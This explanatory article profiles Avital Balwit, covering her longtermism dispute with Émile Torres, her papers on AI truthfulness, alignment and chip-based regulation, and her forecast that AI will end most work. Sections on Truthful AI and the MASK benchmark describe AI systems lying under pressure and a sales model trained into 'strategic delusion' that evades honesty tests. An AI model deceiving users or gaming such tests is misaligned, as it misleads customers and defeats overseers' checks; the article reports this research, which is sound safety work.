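# Avital Balwit on AI, work and the future

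## Who is Avital Balwit, and what has she written about AI?

Avital Balwit is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. She also writes essays, the best known of which is *My Last Five Years of Work*, published in the magazine Palladium on 17 May 2024. In it she expects AI to end most employment and asks whether people could be happy without jobs.

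She expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can do. Her evidence comes largely from language models such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. If machines took most jobs, people would need another source of money. A common suggestion is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

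### From Virginia to Anthropic

Balwit double-majored in cognitive science and in political and social thought at the University of Virginia. In November 2020 she won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for two years of graduate study at Oxford. She was one of 32 Americans chosen that year from 953 applicants, according to the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Fourth Year Jefferson Scholar selected to receive a Rhodes Scholarship* (2020).

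In the University of Virginia's announcement *Avital Balwit, UVA’s 55th Rhodes Scholar, Seeks to Prevent ‘Existential Risk’*, Balwit said she planned to do a philosophy degree on existential risks (catastrophes that could end the human race), go to law school, work in government, and eventually become a diplomat or elected official. Anton Korinek, an economics professor at Virginia, said in the same announcement that she wanted to work on how advanced AI might bring vast prosperity or cause mass unemployment. The two later wrote *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals an AI system should serve.

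By about the end of 2021, Balwit was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran. That year she co-wrote *Truthful AI*, on how to get AI systems to avoid stating falsehoods. She then joined the Future Fund, a grantmaking body funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In an online comment, she defended a competition offering up to five prizes of $100,000 for blogs. She relayed a colleague's estimate that, with 100 entrants, each could expect about $5,000 for the equivalent of a part-time job over a year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. An unofficial profile, *VIP Avital Balwit* (2025), also credits her with grantmaking in AI safety and biosecurity, and with managing a campaign for the US House of Representatives.

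Balwit was at Anthropic by May 2024. A chief of staff is a senior aide who helps an executive with whatever the job requires, such as preparing decisions, drafting documents and following up on what other people have promised. For Balwit this has meant a lot of writing, including the memos, strategy documents and talking points she mentions in a 2025 essay with the economist Tyler Cowen. Part of the essay appears on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, as *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025).

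The chief of staff role at Anthropic is unusual. Fore (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff* that Amodei manages nobody else, while the average chief executive manages around ten people. Every other senior leader reports to his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Fore does not name the chief of staff. The role puts its holder very close to Amodei but gives them no authority over the other executives.

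### Her defence of longtermism

In her longest argument from her Oxford period, which is only partly about AI, Balwit defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists reason that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people today can make their lives better or worse, or prevent them from existing.

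In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, Balwit (2021) disputed two essays by the philosopher Émile Torres, who published as Phil Torres at the time. She posted it on 13 December 2021 on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She wrote it because people outside the movement kept asking her about Torres's essays, and she had nothing good to send them. Torres then reprinted her post in *A Harmful Idea*, with rebuttals between the paragraphs. Balwit linked to the rebuttal under her own post, without endorsing it.

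Balwit and Torres disagree partly over a quotation. Torres had quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. Balwit points out that the sentence opens with "for standard utilitarians", so Bostrom was working out what one ethical theory implies. Torres replied that the target was the view, not Bostrom, and that the philosopher Peter Singer discusses Bostrom's view in the same way. That is a fair defence of attacking the view, but it does little to justify cutting the three words that limit the conclusion to standard utilitarians.

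Her defence of Nick Beckstead is weaker. His doctoral thesis suggests that saving a life in a rich country may, other things being equal, do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country. Balwit answers that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries, and that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight poverty while living on about $20,000 a year. Torres rightly dismisses the donations as irrelevant, because they are evidence about Beckstead's character and not about his theory. And if the theory favours saving lives in poor countries only because it costs less, a critic can still object to it for that reason.

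Balwit and Torres disagree most deeply about people who do not exist yet and may never exist. Torres had complained that longtermists treat the loss of humanity's "potential" as a harm beyond the deaths of the living. Balwit says that potential just means the billions of people who would otherwise have lived. If everyone on Earth discovered that they were sterile, she thinks something bad would have happened beyond the disappointment of would-be parents, because nobody would be around later to hear music or laugh at a joke. She borrows a second case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The world might be full again several thousand years after the first war, but it would stay empty of people forever after the second.

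Torres answers with two hypothetical people, Joey and Suzy. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, timed to go off in 1,000 years and kill a million people. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If only the total happiness in the world counts, and the totals match, then Joey and Suzy have done equal wrong. Torres finds this incredible, because the death of a best friend is nothing like the non-birth of a merely possible person. In Torres's view, people today should avoid leaving nuclear waste for whoever comes later, but they have no duty to bring 10⁴⁵ digital people into existence, a number Torres takes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

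Balwit's sterility case makes it plausible that an empty future would be bad. It doesn't show that preventing one matters enough to compete with helping people who are suffering now, as longtermism requires. Her fallback, mentioned only in passing, is that some people think the risk of catastrophe in the next few decades is high enough to justify working to prevent it for the sake of people already alive. Torres's objection doesn't apply to that argument, but the argument doesn't depend on longtermism either.

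Torres also accused longtermists of dismissing lesser disasters, especially climate change. Balwit says they care about climate change and disagree among themselves about whether it could permanently destroy civilisation. She says that not calling it an existential risk is a matter of definition, just as calling one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't imply approval of murder. Longtermists spend less on climate change, she argues, because an extra dollar does more where less has been spent. By her figures, philanthropists were giving climate work $5–9 billion a year, and governments and companies hundreds of billions, while longtermist causes received roughly $200 million a year. This was pretty good advice for a small group of donors in 2021, but a critic will want to know what the theory recommends once the group is no longer small, and Torres put the money committed to effective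 altruism at $46.1 billion. Balwit says longtermists want far more spending than now but disagree about how much.

Another worry is that longtermism could justify atrocities, since almost any harm looks small compared with the entire future. Balwit concedes that it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to this than other ideologies. She points out that longtermists have themselves warned against following expected value (the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability) wherever it leads, and that many of them try to act in ways that several moral theories would approve. She also argues that longtermists are in practice unusually careful not to cause harm, and that many give to charity or avoid meat. This last argument became weaker in 2023, when a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried, one of the best-known donors to longtermist causes, of fraud. People dispute how much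 his ethics had to do with the fraud, and one donor's conduct does not refute a philosophy, but it does count against an argument based on longtermists' character.

Torres's most concrete accusation is that Bostrom's papers endorse pre-emptive violence and appear to endorse worldwide surveillance. Balwit drafted a section on surveillance and pre-emptive war but cut it for length, so her post doesn't address this accusation. Another reply on the same forum, *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that they don't apply to later versions of longtermism, chiefly the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. That position is easier to hold than Balwit's because she defends nearly everyone.

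Torres had also claimed that the longtermists' glorious future consists of technologically enhanced humans, the settlement of space and a utilitarianism that adds up everyone's happiness. Balwit answers that some longtermists do want these things, but that the view does not require them and she is not a utilitarian herself. She thinks longtermists share the wish to avoid extinction and "lock-in", meaning a state of affairs, such as a permanent surveillance dictatorship, that later generations could not undo. Torres thinks the underlying moral theory matters more than this suggests. A contractualist, roughly someone who judges an act by whether one could justify it to each person it affects, owes nothing to people who never come to exist, and so has little reason to accept longtermism. Both are probably right, since many moral theories support a mild longtermism but few support the version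 with the astronomical numbers.

Torres's last objection was that longtermism defeats itself, because advanced technology is more likely to kill humanity than to save it. Balwit replies that many longtermists share this fear and would slow technology down if they could. She says they can't stop it on their own, so they try to steer it by getting protective technologies built before dangerous ones and by working with the safety teams inside AI companies. Balwit later went to work for an AI company herself. The obvious objection is that a company building the most capable models also speeds up AI development. Her post, which discusses outside researchers advising safety teams, does not answer that objection.

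### The essays on AI

Since then Balwit has written mostly about AI. *How We Can Regulate AI* (2023) proposes regulating AI through the chips it runs on. Her essay with Cowen, on how AI will affect people's sense of who they are, appeared in The Free Press on 12 May 2025. The next day Weiss (2025), in *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, called it the most important essay on AI that the outlet had run, and hosted a livestream with both writers. According to The Free Press, they discussed whether they were helping to build tools that would make them obsolete, and how to adapt.

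In *How I Use Claude* (2024), Balwit describes going from occasional experiments to using Claude several times a day to draft longer emails, shorten documents and practise German alongside a human tutor. She found that writing a prompt for a short message can take as much effort as writing the message.

Balwit thinks careers are ending, but *Career Advice from the AI Frontier* (2025) offers advice for the time that remains. She expects that within a few years AI systems could surpass young workers' cognitive abilities, but she is much less sure how quickly the economy will adopt them. Until it does, she advises people to learn fast, drop outdated expertise without regret, and spend less effort producing text and more on deciding what is worth producing and judging the result. She describes her own role in many emails and memos as that of an editor-in-chief. She still writes some pieces without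 AI, because struggling with the ideas develops her thinking even when the result is no better. She also warns against basing one's self-worth on intelligence, since people can also cultivate kindness, courage and humour.

In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit rejects the suspicion that AI researchers are building an idol to replace a lost faith. When the researchers she has met joke about building God, they are referring to how powerful they expect the technology to be, not to anything supernatural. But she grants that a largely materialist community has unintentionally picked up some features of a religion, including the expectation of a sweeping transformation soon, and she wishes it had clearer moral guidance. Critics sometimes use the resemblance to dismiss the forecasts. This is a poor argument because a prediction held with religious fervour can still be true, though the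 fervour is a decent reason to double-check the evidence.

*The Coming Age of Hyper-Mediation* argues that as AI systems generate more information, people will need other AI systems to interpret it for them. Balwit thinks this delegation can enrich people, but they will have to trust the tools and may lose skills by relying on them.

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Truthful AI* (co-author) | Standards of truthfulness for AI systems |
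| 2022 | *Aligned with Whom?* (with Anton Korinek) | Whose goals AI should serve |
| 2023 | *How We Can Regulate AI* | Regulation through chips |
| 17 May 2024 | *My Last Five Years of Work* | The end of most employment |
| 2024 | *How I Use Claude* | Everyday use of a language model |
| 12 May 2025 | Free Press essay (with Tyler Cowen) | AI and human identity |
| 2025 | *Career Advice from the AI Frontier* | Working life while AI improves |

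Balwit says in the Palladium essay that she writes in a personal capacity, so her forecasts should not be read as Anthropic's policy. She still has a stake in the subject, because Anthropic sells the technology she writes about, and in the piece with Cowen she calls Claude "our product". Fore put the company's value at $965 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Announcements* record that on 10 November 2026 it began pitching its shares to investors ahead of a stock-market listing. Someone who believes that AI will soon do most office work has a reason to buy those shares.

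Torres made a complaint of this kind about the longtermism post, saying that Balwit, as a researcher at Bostrom's institute, was defending her boss. That was a reason to check her arguments, but it didn't refute them, and the same applies to her essays on AI. Her concern with mass unemployment also predates Anthropic, since Korinek described it in 2020, when Balwit was an undergraduate planning to go to law school.

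## What rules for AI has she proposed?

Between 2021 and 2023, Balwit published two co-authored papers and one solo essay on how to govern AI.

### Rules against AI lies

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that society should hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. It also argues that the threats that deter people from lying, such as losing their reputation, their job or a lawsuit, work badly on AI systems. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. A single system could also tell personalised lies to millions of people. Strict rules would be less of a burden for AI than for humans. A company can record everything its system outputs and computers could do much of the checking, while hardly anyone would accept such monitoring of human speech.

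Balwit is the fifth of the paper's eight authors. The contributions statement lists other people as each section's main authors, and her as one of four who "contributed significant ideas". She was willing to sign the paper, but it doesn't show which of its arguments are hers.

The paper defines a lie as a false statement strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no optimisation for truth. This definition doesn't require intent, so if a company rewards a system for clicks and false headlines get more of them, training can produce lies even if nobody at the company wants them.

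Evans and colleagues then separate two properties that people tend to run together. A system is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it asserts only what is true:

Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S))

Here ∀S means "for every statement S", and the arrow means "implies". In practice they also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, since no system that says much is always right. An honest system is also truthful if all its beliefs are true, but it may pass on any false belief it has.

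A company could exploit that gap. Suppose it trains an AI system to sell hats that block only UVB, one part of the sun's ultraviolet (UV) light. Customers would prefer a hat that blocks almost all UV. The company rewards the system for sales and penalises it for saying anything it doesn't believe.

| What the system believes | What it tells customers | Sales | Honesty test | Truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
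| Only UVB | Only UVB | Fewer | Pass | Pass |
| Only UVB | Almost all UV | More | Fail | Fail |
| Almost all UV | Almost all UV | More | Pass | Fail |

The system in the last row earns the most reward, so training pushes towards it. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. A developer could cause it deliberately, or training could produce it by accident, and an honesty test would miss it either way. This is one reason they would rather check a system's statements against the facts than against its beliefs. Another is that nobody is sure how to tell what an AI system believes.

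Their standard forbids only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. To judge the hat seller, one could compare its claim with what other shops' AI systems would say about the same hats. If nearly all of them would be more accurate, or would admit that they didn't know, the claim was negligent. A company therefore couldn't excuse itself by deploying a stupid system, and the standard would get stricter as AI improved. The paper concedes that this comparison fails if every shop has the same incentive to exaggerate. The judges would then need an AI system of their own to compare with.

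Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Certifiers can examine a system before it does damage, but it may behave differently with real customers. Adjudicators see real conversations with customers, though often only the ones that somebody reports.

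Building truthful systems is a separate problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned by imitating text from the web, including false claims such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues suggest training on texts that people have selected or annotated for accuracy, retrieving facts from trusted sources, and rewarding answers that careful human judges rate as true. Eventually the judges will face claims they can't check themselves, and the ideas for that stage are more speculative. For instance, AI systems could help people evaluate other AI systems, or researchers could learn to read a system's internal workings well enough to build a lie detector.

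The obvious worry is who would decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues themselves bring up Orwell's Ministry of Truth. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, later judges could follow their precedents, and developers could train new systems on the results, so a political error could last after that government had gone. As safeguards, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, including that the Earth is flat. They would also have judges reopen old rulings when evidence changes, spread the judging over several bodies or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, and not apply the rules to human speech. These safeguards would help, but the paper acknowledges that having more bodies also gives interest groups more chances to capture one.

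Another major weakness of the standard is that it almost never requires a system to volunteer information, so the hat seller could praise the brim and not mention the UV light that gets through. Evans and colleagues reply that customers can ask follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A customer might ask, "Would I change my mind about this hat if I researched it for a day?" A truthful system would have to say yes or refuse to answer, and a refusal ought to make the customer suspicious. This works for customers who already have doubts, but the customers most at risk are those who don't think to ask.

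### What honesty tests have found

Evans and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to test an arbitrary AI system for honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found a rough way to do it. They asked language models factual questions several times in a neutral setting and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Separately, they gave the model a reason to say something else, for example by asking it to continue a draft that already contained a falsehood. If its answer under pressure contradicted its belief, they counted it as a lie.

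They ran this test on 30 models with 1,500 examples. Among the ten models whose rates they list, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and xAI's Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time, which suggests the test measures something real.

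Newer models do better on *MASK*, a leaderboard of 500 private examples run by Scale Labs, which helped to build the test. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided lying in 95% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 82%. But evasive answers and unstable beliefs count as not lying, and Scale Labs says they make up roughly 25–35% of responses. A model that scores 95% may therefore have told the truth as little as 60% of the time.

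*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar experiment, which also found that neither greater size nor better reasoning guarantees that a model is honest. Reasoning seems to help some models, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 72% without it.

Some of the lies in MASK don't deceive the user. About an eighth of the private examples ask for disinformation, and *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) treats writing it on request as a matter of harmlessness rather than honesty towards the user, which seems right. The researchers also tested a method for training deception out of models. On 300 MASK examples, it halved lying under pressure in both of their models but reduced falsehoods in requested writing by only a quarter.

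None of this solves strategic delusion. The deluded hat seller would give the same false answer with and without pressure, so MASK would mark it as honest.

At least one developer has made such a test a condition of release. xAI (2025) published a risk framework in August of that year. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its requirement of a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK. That limit is very lenient, since only Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have failed it among the ten models that Ren and colleagues list. The post itself objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

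According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company now also lowers a model's reward during training when another model judges its behaviour harmful, and measures lying with a modified version of MASK. In its June framework, xAI (2026) promises to train its models not to deceive and to test them for deception, but the section on loss of control sets no maximum rate of lying.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model basically never to lie, even to be kind, and not to create false impressions with technically true statements. In the paper's terms, this is closer to honesty than to truthfulness, but it covers the hat seller's silence about UV light if the silence is meant to mislead.

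A July 2025 order by President Trump comes closer to a standard of truth. It requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and stay ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. Supporters and critics disagree about whether this removes a bias or imposes one, and an official judge of AI truthfulness would constantly face that dispute.

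### Whose goals should an AI system serve?

A perfectly truthful system could still do a lot of harm, since truthfulness covers only what it says. AI alignment is the broader problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, complain that writers on alignment talk about "our goals" without explaining who "we" are. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone the system affects.

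Their best example is Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics more polarised. The kind of alignment failure depends on Mark's reaction, even though the software is the same. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is social.

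Economists call the polarisation an externality because it affects people who haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated. Better engineering would help Mark if he is dismayed by this, but if he is indifferent, it would only make him more effective. Someone else would then have to restrain him, so Korinek and Balwit think social alignment needs governance. They suggest impact assessments, bans on the worst uses of AI, taxes on harmful ones, and rules that apply directly to AI systems as well as to their operators.

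Society would also have to know what it wants, and voting doesn't always settle that. Suppose three voters rank three policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each policy loses to another. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect the preferences that people broadly share, and leave governance to resolve the conflicts that remain.

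This is sensible, but it offers little guidance on the subject Balwit later focused on. The paper lists lost jobs and lower wages among the externalities of AI, and suggests that a society that wants to distribute income more fairly could tax excessive automation and compensate the workers who lose out. People disagree about how much automation is excessive, but the authors expect nearly everyone to object to an AI system that replaced all human labour without leaving people enough to live on.

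### Regulating AI through its chips

In *How We Can Regulate AI*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, Balwit proposes that enforcement of AI rules start with the hardware. This approach, known as compute governance, regulates AI by tracking and controlling the chips used to train and run it. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which cost $10,000 to $40,000 each at the time. Fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make them, so a regulator could realistically count the chips.

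Under her plan, a registry would record the owner of every advanced chip, using the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on them. Anyone with a large number of chips would have to preregister each training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They would declare what they were training, what safety measures they had, how the previous model had done on safety tests, and which tests they would run on the new one.

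Checking the declaration is harder, because companies guard the details of their training. Balwit borrows a solution from Yonadav Shavit, then a PhD researcher at Harvard. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of their computations, an algorithm would hide the most sensitive information, and regulators would compare the result with the declaration. She admits that parts of this remain unsolved. As a fallback, data centres could report large training runs and verify their customers' identities, as banks do. She thinks governments could require this immediately. Regulators could punish violations with fines or confiscation, or stop a training run midway.

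All of this works only while the chips stay in countries that enforce the rules. American companies design nearly all the relevant chips, so the United States could use export controls to keep them in those countries. Balwit calls these controls a blunt tool. She would prefer rules that apply only to the few companies that can afford the riskiest projects and are light enough that other countries choose to enforce them.

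She also considers whether developers could escape the rules by training models on scattered, ordinary computers. By her estimate, 10,000 MacBook Pros running for a month could supply the computation that went into GPT-3. That is 7.2 million laptop-hours (10,000 × 30 × 24). At that rate, 600,000 laptops would each have to run for 12 hours, or one night.

The 10,000 laptops would cost $24 million, two to six times the $4–12 million that training GPT-3 probably cost originally. By 2023, training it probably cost less than $1 million. The comparison somewhat overstates the laptops' relative cost, since the buyer would keep them afterwards. But it also leaves out the time they would spend waiting for data from one another, and Balwit says the setup is infeasible for now. Buying 600,000 laptops would cost $1.44 billion, so the one-night version depends on volunteers lending machines they already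 own. She concludes that decentralised training would remain inefficient and that intelligence agencies could probably detect a large attempt.

Decentralised training has progressed since then, from a low base. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The training took about a fifth as much computation as GPT-3's and ran on data-centre chips, not laptops. For INTELLECT-2, in May 2025, the company started from a model that Alibaba had already trained and released, so it skipped the most expensive stage of training.

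Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem for her plan. In her essay, Balwit worries about criminals stealing a model, but not about companies giving one away. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. It used chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, for anyone to download. A registry might help detect a training run, but it's no use for recalling a model that people have already downloaded, and they need far fewer chips to run it than DeepSeek needed to train it.

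Governments have meanwhile adopted one of the easier parts of the plan, singling out models by the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ operations. xAI bases its list of main risks on the Act's code of practice. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety frameworks. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so Balwit's 600,000 laptops would need about a month of nights to reach the EU threshold and most of a year of nights to reach California's.

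Neither law creates a chip registry. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would come closer by requiring a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, loosening the controls that Balwit had counted on to keep chips in regulated countries.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. By Balwit's figures, the cost of training GPT-3 fell by at least three-quarters in about three years. If computation keeps getting cheaper, more companies will be able to afford a training run above a fixed threshold, and rules meant for a handful of firms will cover many more. Raising the threshold would keep that number small, but it would also exempt models that regulators had considered dangerous enough to watch.

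## Why does she expect AI to end most work, and is it happening?

In *My Last Five Years of Work*, Balwit gives growing computation as one of her main reasons for expecting jobs to disappear. A year earlier, in her chip proposal, she treated it as something to regulate.

### How the forecast works

Balwit starts with knowledge work, which is mainly reading, analysing, deciding and writing. Knowledge workers often point out that AI hasn't written an award-winning book, and she replies that most of them haven't either. An employer compares AI with the person who would otherwise do the task, not with the best person in the world. In 2024 she granted that, by this standard, it was fairer to object that AI couldn't yet write long programs or do more than basic mathematics on its own.

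She expects such gaps to close because models predictably improve with more computing power, more and better data, and better algorithms. She is relying on scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). But this law covers only text prediction. Nobody has a formula for how much computation it takes to replace a tax accountant, so that part of the forecast is an extrapolation from how much more useful each model has been than the last. Balwit also says that the improvement lasts only until the inputs run out.

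She warns against reading much into a quiet few months. She compares making a model to baking a cake. The developers mix the data and algorithms, leave the model "in the oven" on a large number of computers for several months, and decorate it with some further training at the end. Most of its ability comes from the baking, so an apparent plateau may only mean that the next model isn't out yet. But if several new models came out and none was much better, progress really would have slowed. The analogy is also dated, because the further training now matters a lot. DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model R1 by training its existing V3 further.

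Balwit expects remote work to go first, because AI will do better at "essentially anything that a remote worker can do". Her early examples are copywriting, tax preparation and customer service. She thinks electricians, gardeners and hair stylists will last much longer, because robots are improving more slowly than language models. Regulation will also keep people in medicine and the civil service for longer, though in shrinking numbers. She expects some jobs, such as babysitting, counselling and the priesthood, to survive because customers want a human even if a machine is better. Collier's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* describes an emerging consensus that relationships will be left for people, and the economist Alex Imas calls this kind of employment "the relational sector".

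This order leaves a gap in the argument. About 36.9% of American wage and salary workers could work at home in 2024–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*. If AI took all of those jobs and no others, 63.1% would remain. For most work to end, capable robots would have to arrive or regulated and in-person jobs would have to collapse, and Balwit gives no date for either. She also says jobs where people prefer humans could keep about as many people in the labour force as now, if falling prices make their wages go far enough.

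### Three years or five?

Alan Thompson, who writes about AI, archived Balwit's essay under its original title, *My last three years of work* (2024). That version begins, "These next three years might be the last few years that I work." On Palladium's site, the title now has "Five" in it, and the essay shows a second date, 21 July 2026, next to the original one. Counting from 17 May 2024, three years end in May 2027 and five in May 2029. The number five was already in the archived version, where she expects people with manual skills to work for "much longer than five more years".

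Whichever number one uses, the claim is weaker than the title. Balwit says "might", gives no probability, and is talking about her own working life. She writes that the technology seems likely, "should it arrive", to end employment as she knows it. She is more confident about the technology itself, and expects the field to "soon" reach a system that can do anything.

Journalists dropped some of Balwit's hedging. The full headline of Royle's *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left* (Fortune, 4 June 2024) adds that AI "will replace her". Royle lists software development and contract law among the first jobs AI will eliminate, whereas Balwit had seen only "the beginnings" of automation in them. The article also cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could force nearly 12 million Americans to switch jobs by 2030, which is very different from predicting the end of most work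 because those people would still be employed.

### What AI can do

The Remote Labor Index comes close to testing Balwit's claim about remote workers. It consists of real freelance assignments in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web design. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects from 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which helped to build the test. Human judges make the comparison Balwit asked for, between the AI system's work and that of the professional who did the job, and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good.

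When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best AI agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later the figure was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe (2026) cites that score in *The Looming Labor Cliff* and warns that it doesn't mean 41.3% of jobs will disappear.

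| AI system | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise came from giving the models better tools. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Employers can use the same tools, so the gain is still relevant to jobs. Longer projects were no harder for the models than short ones, which weakens the objection about long tasks that Balwit took seriously in 2024. The models failed at particular skills, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, some of which take a professional little time.

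A capable system also has to be cheaper than the worker. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each success would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), against the median fee of $200. Someone would also have to identify the successful projects. That takes skill, because an attractive picture from an image generator can hide flaws in the work, as it did with GPT-5.5's malformed 3D model of a bathroom. An automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' figure. At a 41.3% success rate the economics look much better, but a client who can't judge the work still needs an expert.

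Office work is less self-contained than a freelance project. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, no model met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Even if models fall short of that standard, a company could still cut staff by having fewer people finish the work that models start.

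There are early signs of progress on physical work too. Hinchcliffe reports that in Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8% in a simulation where a model controls two robot arms. Success in a simulation doesn't mean AI can replace an electrician, but the gap between AI taking over desk work and manual work may be shorter than Balwit thought.

AI can't yet do everything a remote worker can do, and May 2027 is only five months away. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, and May 2029 is 29 months away. I would not bet heavily against the later date, at least on what AI will be able to do.

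### What companies get out of it

Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute this to the benchmarks, which often cover only tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train their models to pass. Another possible reason is that AI can speed up one part of a job without doing much for the rest.

Take a hypothetical software company. Coding takes up a fraction f of the work behind each release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by a factor of

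1 ÷ (1 − f + f/2.8)

If f is 0.36, this equals about 1.3, so coding that is 180% faster gives the company 30% more releases. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56% (1 ÷ 0.64), because people would still need the same time to decide what to build, review it and test it. This is a problem for anyone who expects faster coding alone to transform the economy, but less of a problem for Balwit, who expects AI to take over the reviewing and testing as well.

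### What has happened to jobs

The United States did not have mass unemployment in August 2026. The unemployment rate was 4.14%, and 80.39% of people aged 25 to 54 had a job, according to official figures in economist Guy Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (August)* (2026). Payrolls grew by 162,000 that month, though Berger thought the underlying trend was mediocre. Three weeks later, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026), he saw growing evidence that the year's recovery had regained some momentum.

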